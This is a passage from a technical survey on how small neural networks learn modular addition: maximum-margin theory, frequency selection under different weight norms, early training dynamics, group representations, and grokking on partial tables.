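Under $L_{2,3}$, every additional frequency increases the margin, as the theorem predicts. Under L2, two frequencies give the largest margin, although using all six comes within 5% of it. The gap widens as $p$ grows. For $p=71$, the five frequencies 1, 5, 14, 17 and 25 have a relative L2 margin of 0.296, compared with 0.171 for all 35 (own calculation).

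The network with all frequencies at equal strength is still a local optimum in this family. If one frequency becomes slightly weaker, the margin over the highest-scoring wrong answer shrinks by more than the smaller norm makes up for. The network with two frequencies is also a local optimum, because new frequencies cannot enter gradually. Under L2, the number of frequencies may therefore depend on where training starts (own calculation).

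These figures compare only networks of one kind, so they do not prove that the maximum-margin solution under L2 consists of single-frequency neurons. As with parity, the certificate method does not settle the question under L2, because no network that solves the task can reach the method's upper bound.

He et al. seem to reach the opposite conclusion, but they held the number of neurons fixed. They compared quadratic networks with limited and full sets of frequencies and found that the full set gave the largest gap between the scores of the correct and wrong answers. If all neurons are active and have the same norm, the network's L2 norm is the same whichever frequencies they use, and only $D$ matters. Using fewer frequencies helps under L2 only if the unneeded neurons shrink to zero.

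### What squared error adds

Tian trained quadratic networks with L2 weight decay, but used squared error instead of cross-entropy. The target score is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, up to a constant, so an exact fit requires every frequency at equal strength. For $p=71$, each missing frequency leaves 1/35 of the initial loss (own calculation).

Squared error thus requires all frequencies without any appeal to the margin. This also applies to Gromov's 2023 networks.

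The norm still affects how many neurons each frequency gets. About 95% of the solutions Tian found by gradient descent matched constructions with four or six neurons per frequency, while the construction in the theorem on addition uses eight. Computing the same cosine with six neurons instead of eight lowers the squared L2 norm by 9% but does not change the $L_{2,3}$ norm (own calculation).

### Why L2 suits a ReLU network

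For a two-layer ReLU network, L2 is the matched norm. A neuron's output and its share of the squared L2 norm both grow with the square of the length of its weight vector, so the network can spread the weight over more neurons and produce the same output without increasing the norm.

As a result, part of the theorem on addition carries over to ReLU networks. If $p$ is prime, the best single ReLU neuron under the class-weighted margin, whatever its shape, can be copied once for every symmetry of the addition table. Each symmetry combines a shift of $a$, a shift of $b$ and multiplication of all numbers by the same non-zero factor. In a network of all these copies with equal norms, the correct answer has the same lead over every wrong answer for every pair, so the network forms a certificate pair with the uniform weighting. In a wide enough ReLU network with the largest L2 margin, all wrong answers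 to a pair therefore have the same score. As in the quadratic case, this requires every frequency to appear in the output weights (own calculation).

In 2023, Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 500 neurons on addition mod 71, using an L2 penalty of $10^{-4}$. Its neurons spread almost evenly over the frequencies, much as in their quadratic network. The researchers take such results as a sign that the theory may transfer to other architectures and norms. The calculation above supports this for the frequencies but does not settle the shape of the weights.

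### Cosines or square waves

In the ReLU network of Morwani and colleagues, each neuron had only about 90% of its input-weight power in one frequency, so the weights were not pure cosines. Swaroop (2026) looked more closely at the shape of such weights in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, training 256-neuron ReLU networks on 30% of the addition table mod 97 using AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and 15 random seeds.

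The input weights looked like square waves, with one positive value, one negative value, and values in between only near the sign changes. Most neurons had a clear dominant frequency, and removing the others changed accuracy by only 0.0004. In every neuron with a clear frequency, the two input lists and the output list had the same frequency. The phases satisfied $\theta_u+\theta_v=\theta_w$ almost exactly, with a circular correlation of 0.9986. The shape of the input weights differs from the theorem's prediction, but the frequencies and phases agree with it.

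Swaroop offers an explanation based on accuracy. He built networks by hand with random phases, cosine output weights, and either cosine or square-wave input weights. The table shows their accuracy with 128 neurons, averaged over 40 random seeds.

| Input weights | ReLU | Quadratic activation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines | 74.8% | 99.97% |
| Square waves | 79.7% | 98.6% |

Square waves do better with ReLU and cosines with the quadratic activation, so Swaroop suggests that training moves the weights towards whichever shape suits the activation. The advantage of square waves with ReLU is small, though, at 98.5% against 97.9% for cosines in networks with 256 neurons, the size he trained.

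At $p=71$, a ReLU neuron with square-wave input weights has an average class-weighted margin about 4% higher than a neuron of the same norm with cosine input weights, when each has its best output weights. A maximum-margin ReLU network contains only the best neurons, so none of its neurons has cosine inputs (own calculation). This comparison rules out the cosine as the best shape, but the square wave may not be the best either.

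A perfect square wave has about 81% of its power in its main frequency. A wave that is flat over about 80% of the positions and changes linearly between its two values over the rest has 90% (own calculation). The 90% that Morwani and colleagues measured could therefore come from slightly rounded square waves, but other small additions to a cosine would give the same figure.

AdamW could also favour square waves, since its weight decay acts like a limit on each weight. But Morwani et al. used plain gradient descent and still did not get pure cosines, while He et al. used AdamW for their ReLU network mod 23 and its weights fitted cosines almost perfectly. The runs also differ in modulus, learning rate and the share of the table used for training, so we cannot tell from them which of these determines the shape.

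Width also affects how many frequencies a neuron has. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports experiments on addition mod 59 with 500 networks of each architecture at each of four widths, from 512 to about 16,000 neurons. In the narrower networks, some neurons had a weaker second frequency. It faded as the width grew, and a single sine wave described the neurons better.

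He and colleagues also tested how much the exact activation matters after training by replacing the ReLU in their trained network with other functions, without changing any weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, $x^2$, $x^4$, $x^8$ and the exponential function. It fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers, with $x$ or $x^3$.

ReLU$(z)$ equals $(z+|z|)/2$. When the phases are evenly spread, the $z$ part cancels across neurons, leaving the even function $|z|/2$; the quadratic network's activation is also even. The quadratic theory is therefore a reasonable guide to what a ReLU network computes, even where the weights have different shapes.

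### How many frequencies trained networks use

The first three networks in the table take one-hot vectors directly as input. The fourth, the 2023 transformer of Nanda and colleagues, first passes each number through a trainable embedding.

| Network | Inputs | Possible frequencies | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 500 neurons, mod 71 (Morwani and colleagues) | one-hot | 35 | close to an even spread |
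| ReLU, 512 neurons, mod 23 (He and colleagues) | one-hot | 11 | all 11 |
| ReLU, 256 neurons, mod 97 (Swaroop) | one-hot | 48 | roughly an even spread |
| Transformer, mod 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | trainable embedding | 56 | 5 main ones |

As with the quadratic network mod 71, full coverage in such wide networks is only weak evidence for the maximum-margin theory. The transformer is more informative because it left out most frequencies even though it had the capacity for more.

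*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* traces the difference to the embedding and to depth. The researchers trained ReLU networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on 90% of the addition table, for moduli from 59 to 66. Networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer learned all the frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or more hidden layers sharply reduced the number, and the researchers write that they do not know why.

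The L2 norm may explain the effect of the embedding. With an embedding, the input weights are a product of two matrices, the embedding and the hidden layer's weights. For a given product, the smallest possible sum of the two matrices' squared weights is twice the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. Each frequency needs two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. If the sum of the squared singular values is fixed, splitting it equally among $F$ frequencies makes the sum of the singular values $\sqrt F$ times as large as with one frequency.

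After the best rebalancing between the input and output weights, the normalised L2 margin of such a ReLU network is again proportional to $D/\sqrt F$. The L2 column of the table for $p=13$ therefore applies to it too, and at $p=71$ the five frequencies given above again give a larger margin than all 35 (own calculation). So a few frequencies can give a larger margin than all of them under ordinary weight decay. This does not show that training finds the best set, and the result does not cover networks with one-hot inputs and several hidden layers.

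### Why about $\log n$ frequencies are enough

The same paper also asks how many frequencies a network needs. Its theorem models the score for each answer as a sum of $m$ cosines of equal strength, with frequencies drawn at random. Let $n$ be the modulus. With probability at least $\rho$, every wrong answer scores more than $\delta m$ below the correct one if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

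For $\rho=\tfrac12$ and $\delta=\pi/e^3\approx0.156$, this simplifies to $m>\ln n$. For $n=113$, $\ln n\approx4.7$, so the smallest whole number $m$ can be is five, which is the number of frequencies Nanda and colleagues found.

The close match is partly luck, since it depends on the chosen values of $\rho$ and $\delta$. The proof is also approximate, because it replaces $1-\cos x$ with $x^2/2$, which overstates the gap between the correct and wrong answers, and treats the random frequencies as if they filled space evenly. A standard bound on sums of random numbers avoids both approximations and still gives logarithmic growth, but with 14 frequencies at $n=113$ (own calculation).

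The theorem's margin also differs from the normalised margin because each extra frequency enters at full strength, so part of the increase comes from a larger network. Dividing by the total strength leaves a gap of at least $\delta$, a fixed fraction of the largest $L_{2,3}$ margin. Under L2, the margin must also be divided by $\sqrt m$. It then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ with $\ln n$ frequencies and like $1/\sqrt n$ with all of them (own calculation), so for large moduli a few frequencies give a much larger L2 margin.

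To test the prediction, the researchers counted frequencies in fully connected networks with moduli up to 4,999 and in transformers with moduli up to 4,013. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely for both prime and composite moduli. But the training settings changed with the modulus. In the fully connected networks, the weight decay fell from 0.005 at $n=3$ to $5\times10^{-7}$ at $n=4{,}999$. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the modulus, although it clearly rules out a count that grows in proportion to $n$.

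Wider networks used slightly fewer frequencies. Deeper ones also used fewer, yet had lower loss and larger margins.

The combinations of frequencies that networks learn also fit the margin theory. In 100,000 networks trained on addition mod 91, frequencies 1 and 4 were less common when frequency 2 was present. The researchers explain that related frequencies raise the scores of the same wrong answers. At $p=13$, $D$ is 0.273 for frequencies 1 and 2 together, less than half the 0.656 for frequencies 1 and 5 (own calculation).

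### The clock and the pizza

Networks that use the same frequencies can still combine their inputs in different ways. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that training settings affect whether a transformer learns a method they called the clock or one they called the pizza, and that one network can contain both.

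Both place each number on a circle. With $\omega=2\pi/p$, the number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos\omega a,\sin\omega a)$. In the clock method, the transformer's attention layer, which combines information from the two inputs, produces the point for the sum:

$$\big(\cos\omega(a+b),\ \sin\omega(a+b)\big).$$

In the pizza method it only averages the two points:

$$\tfrac12\big(\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b,\ \sin\omega a+\sin\omega b\big).$$

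The average of the two points lies on the line through the centre at half the sum's angle, so later layers have to double its angle. On a 12-hour clock, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270 degrees. Their average is at 210 degrees, and doubling this gives 420 degrees, or 60 degrees, which is the position of 2, the correct answer. This average is half as far from the centre as the original points. The average of 3 and 9, which are opposite each other, is at the centre, so it has no angle to double (own calculation).

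The weakness comes from a factor $\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)$ in the length of the average. The square of this factor also appears in the quadratic networks that He and colleagues analysed, where both inputs share a weight list. At $p=13$, a frequency-1 neuron in such a network contributes only 1.5% of its full strength when $a$ and $b$ are six apart. Other frequencies make up for this, since the squared factors summed over all six frequencies come to 2.75 for every pair of different numbers and 6 for pairs with $a=b$ (own calculation).

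The maximum-margin network has no such weak pairs. Its input lists $u$ and $v$ can have different phases, so different neurons are weak on different pairs, and the factor averages out across the network. Each neuron adds its two inputs before the activation, as in the pizza, but the network's scores depend only on $a+b-c$, as in the clock (own calculation).

The paper that proves the $\log n$ theorem argues that the clock and pizza methods are versions of one algorithm. It reports results for transformers trained with fixed, uniform attention for the pizza and trainable attention for the clock, and for fully connected networks. In all three kinds of network, the total input to most first-layer neurons was a cosine in $a$ plus a cosine in $b$, both with the same frequency. If that frequency has no common factor with $n$, multiplying all the numbers by a suitable factor mod $n$ turns it into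 frequency 1. After this change, neurons from the three kinds of network looked alike.

The unifying idea is the Chinese remainder theorem. A number mod 91 is determined by its remainders mod 7 and mod 13. For example, if these are 3 and 10, the number is 10. A cosine of frequency 7 mod 91 repeats every 13 positions, so a neuron with this frequency can respond to the remainder mod 13.

A prime modulus has no such divisors, but a neuron's cosine is still high on a group of numbers that lie close together once rescaled to frequency 1. The researchers call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to one of these groups, and several frequencies together single out the correct answer.

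To test this description, they replaced neurons with fitted sine waves. Fully connected networks kept 100% test accuracy under most training settings. In transformers, simple sums of cosines were enough for the first layer, but later layers also contained terms in $\cos(2\pi f(a+b)/n)$, where $f$ is the neuron's frequency.

The evidence that networks tend to learn exact remainders is mixed. On addition mod 66, all architectures favoured frequencies that share a factor with the modulus. On addition mod 91, the 100,000 fully connected networks used all frequencies about equally often.

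The description is also broad. The researchers note that any neuron with cosine weights meets their definition, which is why the proof is short. Their experiments therefore support the maximum-margin prediction about single neurons well beyond the quadratic network, but give less evidence on whether the later layers of a clock and a pizza work in the same way.

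## When in training the features form

A trained network can match a maximum-margin solution even if margin maximisation did not shape its weights. The margin theorems describe the end of training, and single-frequency neurons could form much earlier for a different reason. Since 2024, several groups have tracked the weights during training on the full table. Their results suggest that when the initial weights are very small, each neuron settles on its frequency near the start of training, long before the margin theory applies.

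### The objective when weights are small

When all weights are tiny, every score is close to 0 and the network gives each of the $p$ answers a probability of about $1/p$. The cross-entropy is then approximately

$$\log p-\Big(f_y-\frac1p\sum_c f_c\Big),$$

so lowering the loss means raising the correct score relative to the average score. In their work on addition, He and colleagues point out that this is the average margin that Morwani and colleagues maximise. The average in the formula includes the correct answer, so the bracket equals $(p-1)/p$ times the class-weighted margin with equal weights on the wrong answers. This is the one-neuron objective in the proof for modular addition (own calculation).

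For example, with $p=5$, suppose the correct answer scores 0.1 and the others score 0. The approximation gives a loss 0.0800 lower than for a uniform guess, and the exact difference is 0.0792. If the correct answer scores 1, the approximation gives 0.80 and the exact difference is 0.70 (own calculation).

The class-weighted margin is a sum over neurons, so at this stage each neuron's gradient does not depend on the other neurons. As in the proof for addition, concentrating a neuron's power in fewer frequencies increases its contribution to the margin, so every local maximum over neurons of a fixed length has a single frequency (own calculation). The best neuron at the start of training is therefore the same as the neuron in a maximum-margin solution.

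Squared error leads to the same objective. *Alternating Gradient Flows* gives the highest value of this objective that a neuron of length 1 can reach under squared error. For one-hot inputs, this value is exactly $(p-1)/p$ times the largest margin in the theorem on addition (own calculation).

Lyu and Li's theorem does not cover the start of training. For $p=23$, it applies once the average loss on the full table is below 0.0013, while a uniform guess has an average loss of 3.14 (own calculation). If each neuron already has a single frequency while the loss is near 3.14, the late growth of the margin cannot have caused those single frequencies. This argument requires small starting weights, because a network with very large ones behaves like the neural tangent kernel and its weights barely change direction.

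### How frequencies compete inside a neuron

He and colleagues analyse a quadratic network that uses the same list of weights for both inputs. They train it with cross-entropy on the full table and use gradient flow. For one neuron and one frequency, let $\alpha$ be the amplitude of the wave in the input list and $\beta$ the amplitude in the output list. Let $D$ be the phase error, twice the input phase minus the output phase. While all scores are small,

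$$\dot\alpha=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \dot\beta=p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \dot D=-p\Big(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D .$$

The dots denote rates of change. He et al. print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but their separate equations for the two phases give a plus sign (own calculation).

The equations for one frequency do not contain the amplitudes of any other, so the frequencies evolve in parallel. A frequency's amplitudes grow only when its phase error is below a quarter turn, and the phase error shrinks faster as the amplitudes grow. If the two amplitudes start equal, $\sin D$ falls to a fourteenth of its starting value by the time $\beta$ doubles. The phases therefore align while the weights are still about as small as at the start.

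A frequency also grows faster as it gets larger. If two frequencies in a neuron have no phase error and one starts 10% larger, the smaller one has grown only 10-fold by the time the larger one has grown 100-fold. The larger one then holds more than 99% of the power. A frequency that starts a quarter turn out of phase takes about 21% longer to take off than an aligned one, so starting 21% larger would make up for the error (own calculation).

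He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights decide which frequency wins. What they prove is narrower than what they observe:

- If a neuron starts with one frequency, the others remain negligible during the early stage, and the phase error goes to zero. Their proof of phase alignment uses the simplified equations above.
- If a neuron starts with many frequencies of equal amplitude, the one with the smallest phase error wins, with a probability close to 1 for large $p$.
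- If the amplitudes differ, the larger start has an advantage. They show this only in simulations, although for equal phase errors it follows from the simplified equations, in which doubling both amplitudes halves the time to take off (own calculation).

The same feedback acts between neurons. He and colleagues report that quadratic networks often train unstably, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. In a ReLU network, neurons with equally good directions grow exponentially at the same rate, so a 10% difference in length between two of them stays at 10% (own calculation). This is consistent with their ReLU network trained mod 23, where all neurons ended with similar amplitudes.

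ReLU also changes the shape of the waves. He et al. started neurons with a single frequency and found that, after 30,000 steps, the input lists also contained small components at three and five times that frequency. They prove that, for large $p$, the gradient's contribution to each higher multiple falls like the inverse square of that multiple. The proposition as printed restricts the output list to odd multiples, but in the proof and the experiment the restriction applies to the input list.

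These extra waves arise because the crest of the cosine flattens during training. When an input weight at the crest is added to any weight of the other input, the sum is never negative, so the ReLU is active for every value of the other input. The gradient on the crest weight is then proportional to the sum of all output weights, which is zero, so the weight stops growing. Weights on the slopes still grow, which flattens the crest (own calculation) and pushes the cosine towards the square waves that Swaroop found in trained ReLU networks.

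### Frequencies learned one after another

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes training that starts from weights so small that the loss falls in steps. Neurons are either dormant, with weights near zero, or active. Each dormant neuron turns independently towards the direction that best matches the remaining error, and it turns much faster than it grows. When one becomes large enough to affect the output, it joins the active neurons, which together reduce the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, so the neurons that are still dormant turn towards a new direction.

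The researchers apply this to a quadratic network with separate lists for the two inputs, trained with squared error on the full table. They replace the one-hot vectors with shifted copies of an arbitrary list of $p$ numbers, called the template. The input for $a$ is the template shifted by $a$ places, and the target output is the template shifted by $a+b$ places.

The best dormant neuron provably consists of three cosines at the template's strongest frequency, with matching phases. Six neurons at this frequency are enough to remove its entire share of the loss. By the same argument, applied repeatedly, the network learns the frequencies in order from strongest to weakest in the template.

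In the main simulation, $p$ was 20 and the network had 18 neurons. The template contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order, and the predicted loss closely matched the loss under gradient descent. A tuned neuron's growth rate depends on the cube of the strength, so each frequency should take off about eight times more slowly than the one before it (own calculation).

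The researchers prove that their two-step procedure matches gradient flow for a much simpler linear network. For modular addition, the match is only numerical.

Their theorem also states that the objective of a dormant neuron has no local maxima other than the strongest frequency, which is too strong a claim. If a neuron is tuned to a weaker frequency, adding a wave of the stronger one with a small relative amplitude $\varepsilon$ produces a gain of order $\varepsilon^3$. At fixed length, however, the neuron loses an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$ at its own frequency, so it is at a local maximum. In practice, most neurons would still turn towards the strongest frequency. If the strengths differ by a factor of two and the phases match, a neuron keeps the weaker frequency only if the stronger one holds less than about 1.5% of its power (own calculation).

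For one-hot inputs, all strengths are equal and the boundary moves to 50%. The larger of two aligned frequencies wins, as in the competition He and colleagues describe. The theory predicts no order among the frequencies (own calculation). The two accounts thus agree on the single-neuron stage and differ mainly in the loss they use once neurons start to interact.

### Where the waves come from

Both analyses begin by writing the weights as sums of waves. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that this assumes the answer. They instead derive the waves from the training data, for a two-layer network with separate input lists and a smooth activation, trained with cross-entropy and L2 weight decay from small random weights.

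The analysis starts from a set of statistics of the training data called probability signatures. On the full table, the answer is uniformly distributed given $a$, because each answer occurs once as $b$ varies, so gradient terms that depend only on this distribution vanish. The main remaining statistic is the joint distribution of $b$ and the answer for a given $a$. Written as a matrix, it is a shift by $a$ places, divided by $p$.

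All shifts have the same eigenvectors, the Fourier waves, so in this basis the equations separate into one independent system per frequency. This explains why waves are the natural basis for addition, although for small weights the equations have the same form as those of He and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also apply the method to XOR and report that trained networks developed the frequencies it predicts.

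They also add weight decay. For each frequency, the amplitude of one list grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks all three. One can remove the shrinkage from the equations by measuring time on a slower clock,

$$s=\frac C\lambda\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big),$$

where $C$ is the growth constant (own calculation). This clock never passes $C/\lambda$. If none of a neuron's frequencies would take off by then, the neuron shrinks to zero. Otherwise the first frequency to take off becomes dominant, and its phases line up. Weight decay therefore selects neurons according to their starting weights, and doubling it halves the time available.

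Wang and colleagues tested networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, on 80% of the table, with a tenth of the training labels replaced at random. Most neurons shrank to zero, and those that grew had one dominant frequency. Four strengths of weight decay gave four outcomes:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, fails on held-out pairs |
| 0.0001 | Close to 100% on correct, random and held-out labels |
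| 0.0005 | Learns the rule and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | Does not learn |

These runs support the idea of a threshold, but the main derivation does not cover them because it assumes the full table without errors. For partial tables, Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient is on average a scaled-down version of the full-table gradient, with a sampling error of bounded variance.

### Solutions built from smaller ones

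Tian's 2024 analysis concerns which networks solve the task exactly, and says less about how training reaches them. It uses a quadratic network and a version of squared error that ignores any constant added to all scores. According to He and colleagues, this loss splits into one term per output frequency. Each term depends on the weights only through sums of the form

$$\rho_{k_1k_2k}=\sum_m z_{k_1m}\,z'_{k_2m}\,z''_{km},$$

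where $z$, $z'$ and $z''$ are the Fourier coefficients of neuron $m$'s two input lists and its output list. Sums with $k_1=k_2=k$ must equal 1, and the unwanted ones must vanish.

Tian's algebra uses how these sums change when two networks are combined. Putting the neurons of both networks side by side adds their sums. Pairing every neuron of one network with every neuron of the other, and multiplying their Fourier coefficients frequency by frequency, multiplies the sums. Suppose one network has the wanted sum equal to 1 and the first of two unwanted sums equal to 0, while another has the wanted sum equal to 1 and the second unwanted sum equal to 0. Their product then meets all three conditions, and if the two networks have two and three neurons, the product has six (own calculation).

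Tian argues heuristically that, during training, each $\rho$ moves directly towards its target in an infinitely wide network with symmetric random starting weights and a shortened version of the loss. He and colleagues show that phase alignment and single-frequency neurons would be enough for this to happen. The argument therefore fits their results but does not establish them independently.

### Which representations appear first

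For groups, the small-weight objective and the margin theorem no longer agree. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the competition theory to every finite group. The proof covers the stage in which only the directions of the weight lists change. Every list starts at a random point on a sphere, and all neurons have the same small strength. Each neuron then almost surely settles on one non-trivial irreducible representation.

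The theory also determines which representations the network as a whole uses, but only for commutative groups. Fixing the length of every list also prevents a few neurons from outgrowing the others, as they would in an ordinary quadratic network.

The small-weight objective weights all wrong answers equally, so the best neuron for a representation of dimension $d$ has a value proportional to $1/\sqrt d$. If neurons start with equal lengths and have settled on their representations, those in the six-dimensional representation of $S_5$ take 2.4 times as long to start growing rapidly as those in the sign representation (own calculation). The margin theorem, by contrast, requires every non-trivial representation to appear in the solution.

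Random starting weights have the opposite effect. Before the neuron has turned, the typical size of a representation's contribution to the objective grows in proportion to $d$, because a larger representation has more entries that can combine. So more neurons may turn towards large representations, while the few that turn towards small ones take off sooner (own calculation). The early theory therefore predicts the order in which representations appear more clearly than the number of neurons each one gets.

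*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies the order in which features form. It extends the alternating procedure to sequences of $k$ elements from any finite group, with squared error and starting weights that tend to zero. Its two-layer networks use a polynomial activation of degree $k$ and learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on the strength of each representation in the input encoding. For pairs of one-hot inputs, the $1/\sqrt d$ rule puts low-dimensional representations first (own calculation).

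This order fits the $S_5$ networks that Chughtai and colleagues reported in 2023, which mostly used the sign and standard representations and never the six-dimensional one. However, the $1/\sqrt d$ rule does not explain why those networks used the standard representation more than its product with the sign, since both have dimension 4. The networks also differed too much from the theory's setting to test it cleanly.

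### What each account establishes

| Account | Network and loss | Proved | Simulated, observed or heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, addition | Quadratic, cross-entropy | Early phase alignment; smallest phase error wins at equal amplitudes | Advantage of a larger start; the same pattern with ReLU |
| *Alternating Gradient Flows* | Quadratic, squared error | Best neuron at each step | Match with gradient descent on addition |
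| Tian | Quadratic, squared error | Loss splits by frequency; solutions combine | Movement of the sums during training |
| He and colleagues, groups | Quadratic, lists of fixed length | One representation per neuron; even spread for commutative groups | Even spread in a trained network on a group of 15 elements |
| Marchetti and colleagues | Polynomial of degree $k$, squared error | One representation at a time, in an order set by the encoding | – |
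| Wang and colleagues | Smooth activation, cross-entropy, L2 weight decay | Separate equations per frequency; threshold for growth | Few surviving neurons on a partial table with random labels |

All the proofs use the full table, except Wang and colleagues' bound on the sampling error. Apart from Tian's description of the solutions, the proofs concern small starting weights or a small fixed strength.

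### Tests that could separate the explanations

These accounts and the margin theory all predict single-frequency neurons, so finding such neurons doesn't help us choose between them. The timing of the features is more informative. When He and colleagues simulated a quadratic network from small starting weights, the phases aligned before the amplitudes grew rapidly. Gromov's 2023 networks learned approximate cosines with squared error and no weight decay, so learning them requires neither a cross-entropy margin nor a weight penalty. The evidence favours early competition as the cause of single frequencies in networks that start small.

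The order in which features appear can distinguish the accounts only when the inputs are not one-hot, or when the group has representations of different dimensions. The margin theorems describe the final network and do not predict an order. In the simulation with $p=20$, the frequencies appeared in the predicted order, but no margin theory was tested against that simulation. A similar run on $S_3$ with one-hot inputs would be simple. The early theory predicts that sign neurons start growing rapidly before standard ones, and the margin theorem predicts that the sign representation has only 15% of the cubed neuron length at the end of training. Both predictions can be correct for the same run.

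Another possible test is how the frequencies depend on the starting weights. He and colleagues followed every frequency in a neuron and found that the one that eventually dominated began with a comparatively large amplitude and a small phase error. This is compatible with the margin theorem, which does not specify which neuron learns which frequency. The two accounts differ on how evenly neurons are divided among the frequencies when neurons are scarce. At $p=71$, a network of 210 neurons can reach the largest margin with six neurons for each of the 35 frequencies. If the starting weights assigned the frequencies at random, 15 or 16 of them would get fewer than six neurons (own calculation). A trained network of this width with six neurons at every frequency would be strong evidence that training moves neurons between frequencies to raise the margin. The existing networks of 500 neurons are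 too wide for this test.

Changing the norm while keeping everything else fixed would test the influence of the penalty. Under L2 weight decay, a small neuron shrinks exponentially and stops turning after a limited distance, so a neuron with an unlucky start stays near zero. Suppose the penalty is instead $\lambda$ times the sum of the cubed neuron lengths. A neuron of length $\ell$ whose direction has the value $U$ under the small-weight objective then changes length at the rate

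$$\dot\ell=3\,(U-\lambda)\,\ell^2 .$$

Whether a neuron grows depends on its direction, not its size. If $U<\lambda$, the neuron shrinks, but slowly enough that it keeps turning, and it grows again once its new direction raises $U$ above $\lambda$. For $p=71$ and the penalty of $10^{-4}$ that Morwani and colleagues used, $U$ needs to reach only 22% of its best value for the neuron to grow (own calculation).

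With the same starting weights, L2 should therefore leave many neurons near zero, while the matched norm should revive them. Morwani and colleagues' experiments do not isolate this effect because they changed both the activation and the norm.

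## Training on part of the addition table

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training examples and answering held-out examples correctly. Power and colleagues discovered it in 2022 in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces their set-up with half of the addition table mod 97, and accuracy on the held-out pairs again rises only long after the network has fitted the training pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the same table (1,882 of 9,409 pairs) because, in its experiments, networks trained on larger shares generalised without the delay.

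The theorem on addition assumes training on the full table, which leaves no held-out pairs. Applying it to grokking requires knowing the maximum-margin solution on a partial table and when training approaches that solution.

### What missing pairs do to the proof

The certificate method still works in principle, but it requires finding a weighting of the training pairs that makes its upper bound exact. The equal weights that Morwani and colleagues chose rely on the symmetry of the full table. For example, adding 1 to every $a$ and to every answer turns the full table into itself. The same shift would move some pairs of a random training set into the held-out set, so equal weights are no longer a natural guess.

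The cancellations in the proof also fail when pairs are missing. On the full table mod 5, the products $u_a^2\,w_{a+b}$ add up to zero, but without the pair (3, 4), whose answer is 2, they add up to $-u_3^2\,w_2$. Terms that depend on only one input, and products of waves with different frequencies, can then increase a neuron's margin, so a single frequency may not be best (own calculation).

The argument that every frequency appears has a similar gap. It requires all wrong answers to have equal scores on every pair, but a certificate for a partial table can guarantee this only on training pairs with positive weight. The margin on the training pairs does not directly constrain the scores of the held-out pairs.

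Removing pairs can only raise the largest margin, because the minimum runs over fewer examples. The cosine network in the theorem has the margin $\gamma^*$ on every pair, so it still reaches $\gamma^*$ on any training set, but other networks may now do better. One of them is the memorising network. With $N$ training pairs it needs $2N$ neurons, and its normalised $L_{2,3}$ margin is $2/(3\sqrt3\,N)$. This is larger than $\gamma^*$ when

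$$N<\sqrt{2p}\,(p-1).$$

For $p=97$ the limit is 1,337 pairs, or 14% of the table. With fewer training pairs, a sufficiently wide network with the largest margin cannot be the cosine network. The memorising network gives every answer a score of 0 on every held-out pair, so a network can have a larger margin without generalising (own calculation).

All the experiments in this section use training sets above this limit, but exceeding it doesn't guarantee that the cosine network is optimal. The network would be optimal if some weighting of the training pairs and their wrong answers kept every neuron of length 1 at or below $\gamma^*$. Morwani and colleagues do not construct such a weighting for a partial table, so the maximum-margin solution in that case remains unproved. Li and colleagues trained networks on half the table and found weights of the predicted form, so such weights can appear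 even where the proof does not apply.

### Why the margin takes effect late

The margin-based theory of grokking assumes that the weights start large. If a network is homogeneous of degree $\nu$ and its weights have size $M$, turning the weights by a small relative amount $\delta$ changes the scores by about $M^\nu\delta$. A quadratic network ($\nu=3$) with $M=100$ can therefore change its scores by about 1 when its weights turn by one part in a million. It fits the training pairs while its features barely change from their initial values, much like a linear model on fixed random features (own calculation).

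Weight decay ends this phase. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, analyse gradient flow with an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, from starting weights multiplied by a large factor $\alpha$. They prove that the weights shrink like $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ while their direction barely changes. The weights reach an ordinary size after the time

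$$t\approx\frac1\lambda\log\alpha ,$$

and small turns then no longer suffice to fit the data.

Until shortly before this time, the network classifies like the maximum-margin linear model on its starting features (the neural tangent kernel). Shortly afterwards, the direction of the weights is, at some moments, close to a KKT point of the L2 margin problem for the network itself. Here "shortly" means within any fixed percentage of the switching time, provided that $\alpha$ is large enough. The switch is therefore sharp, which explains why held-out accuracy can jump.

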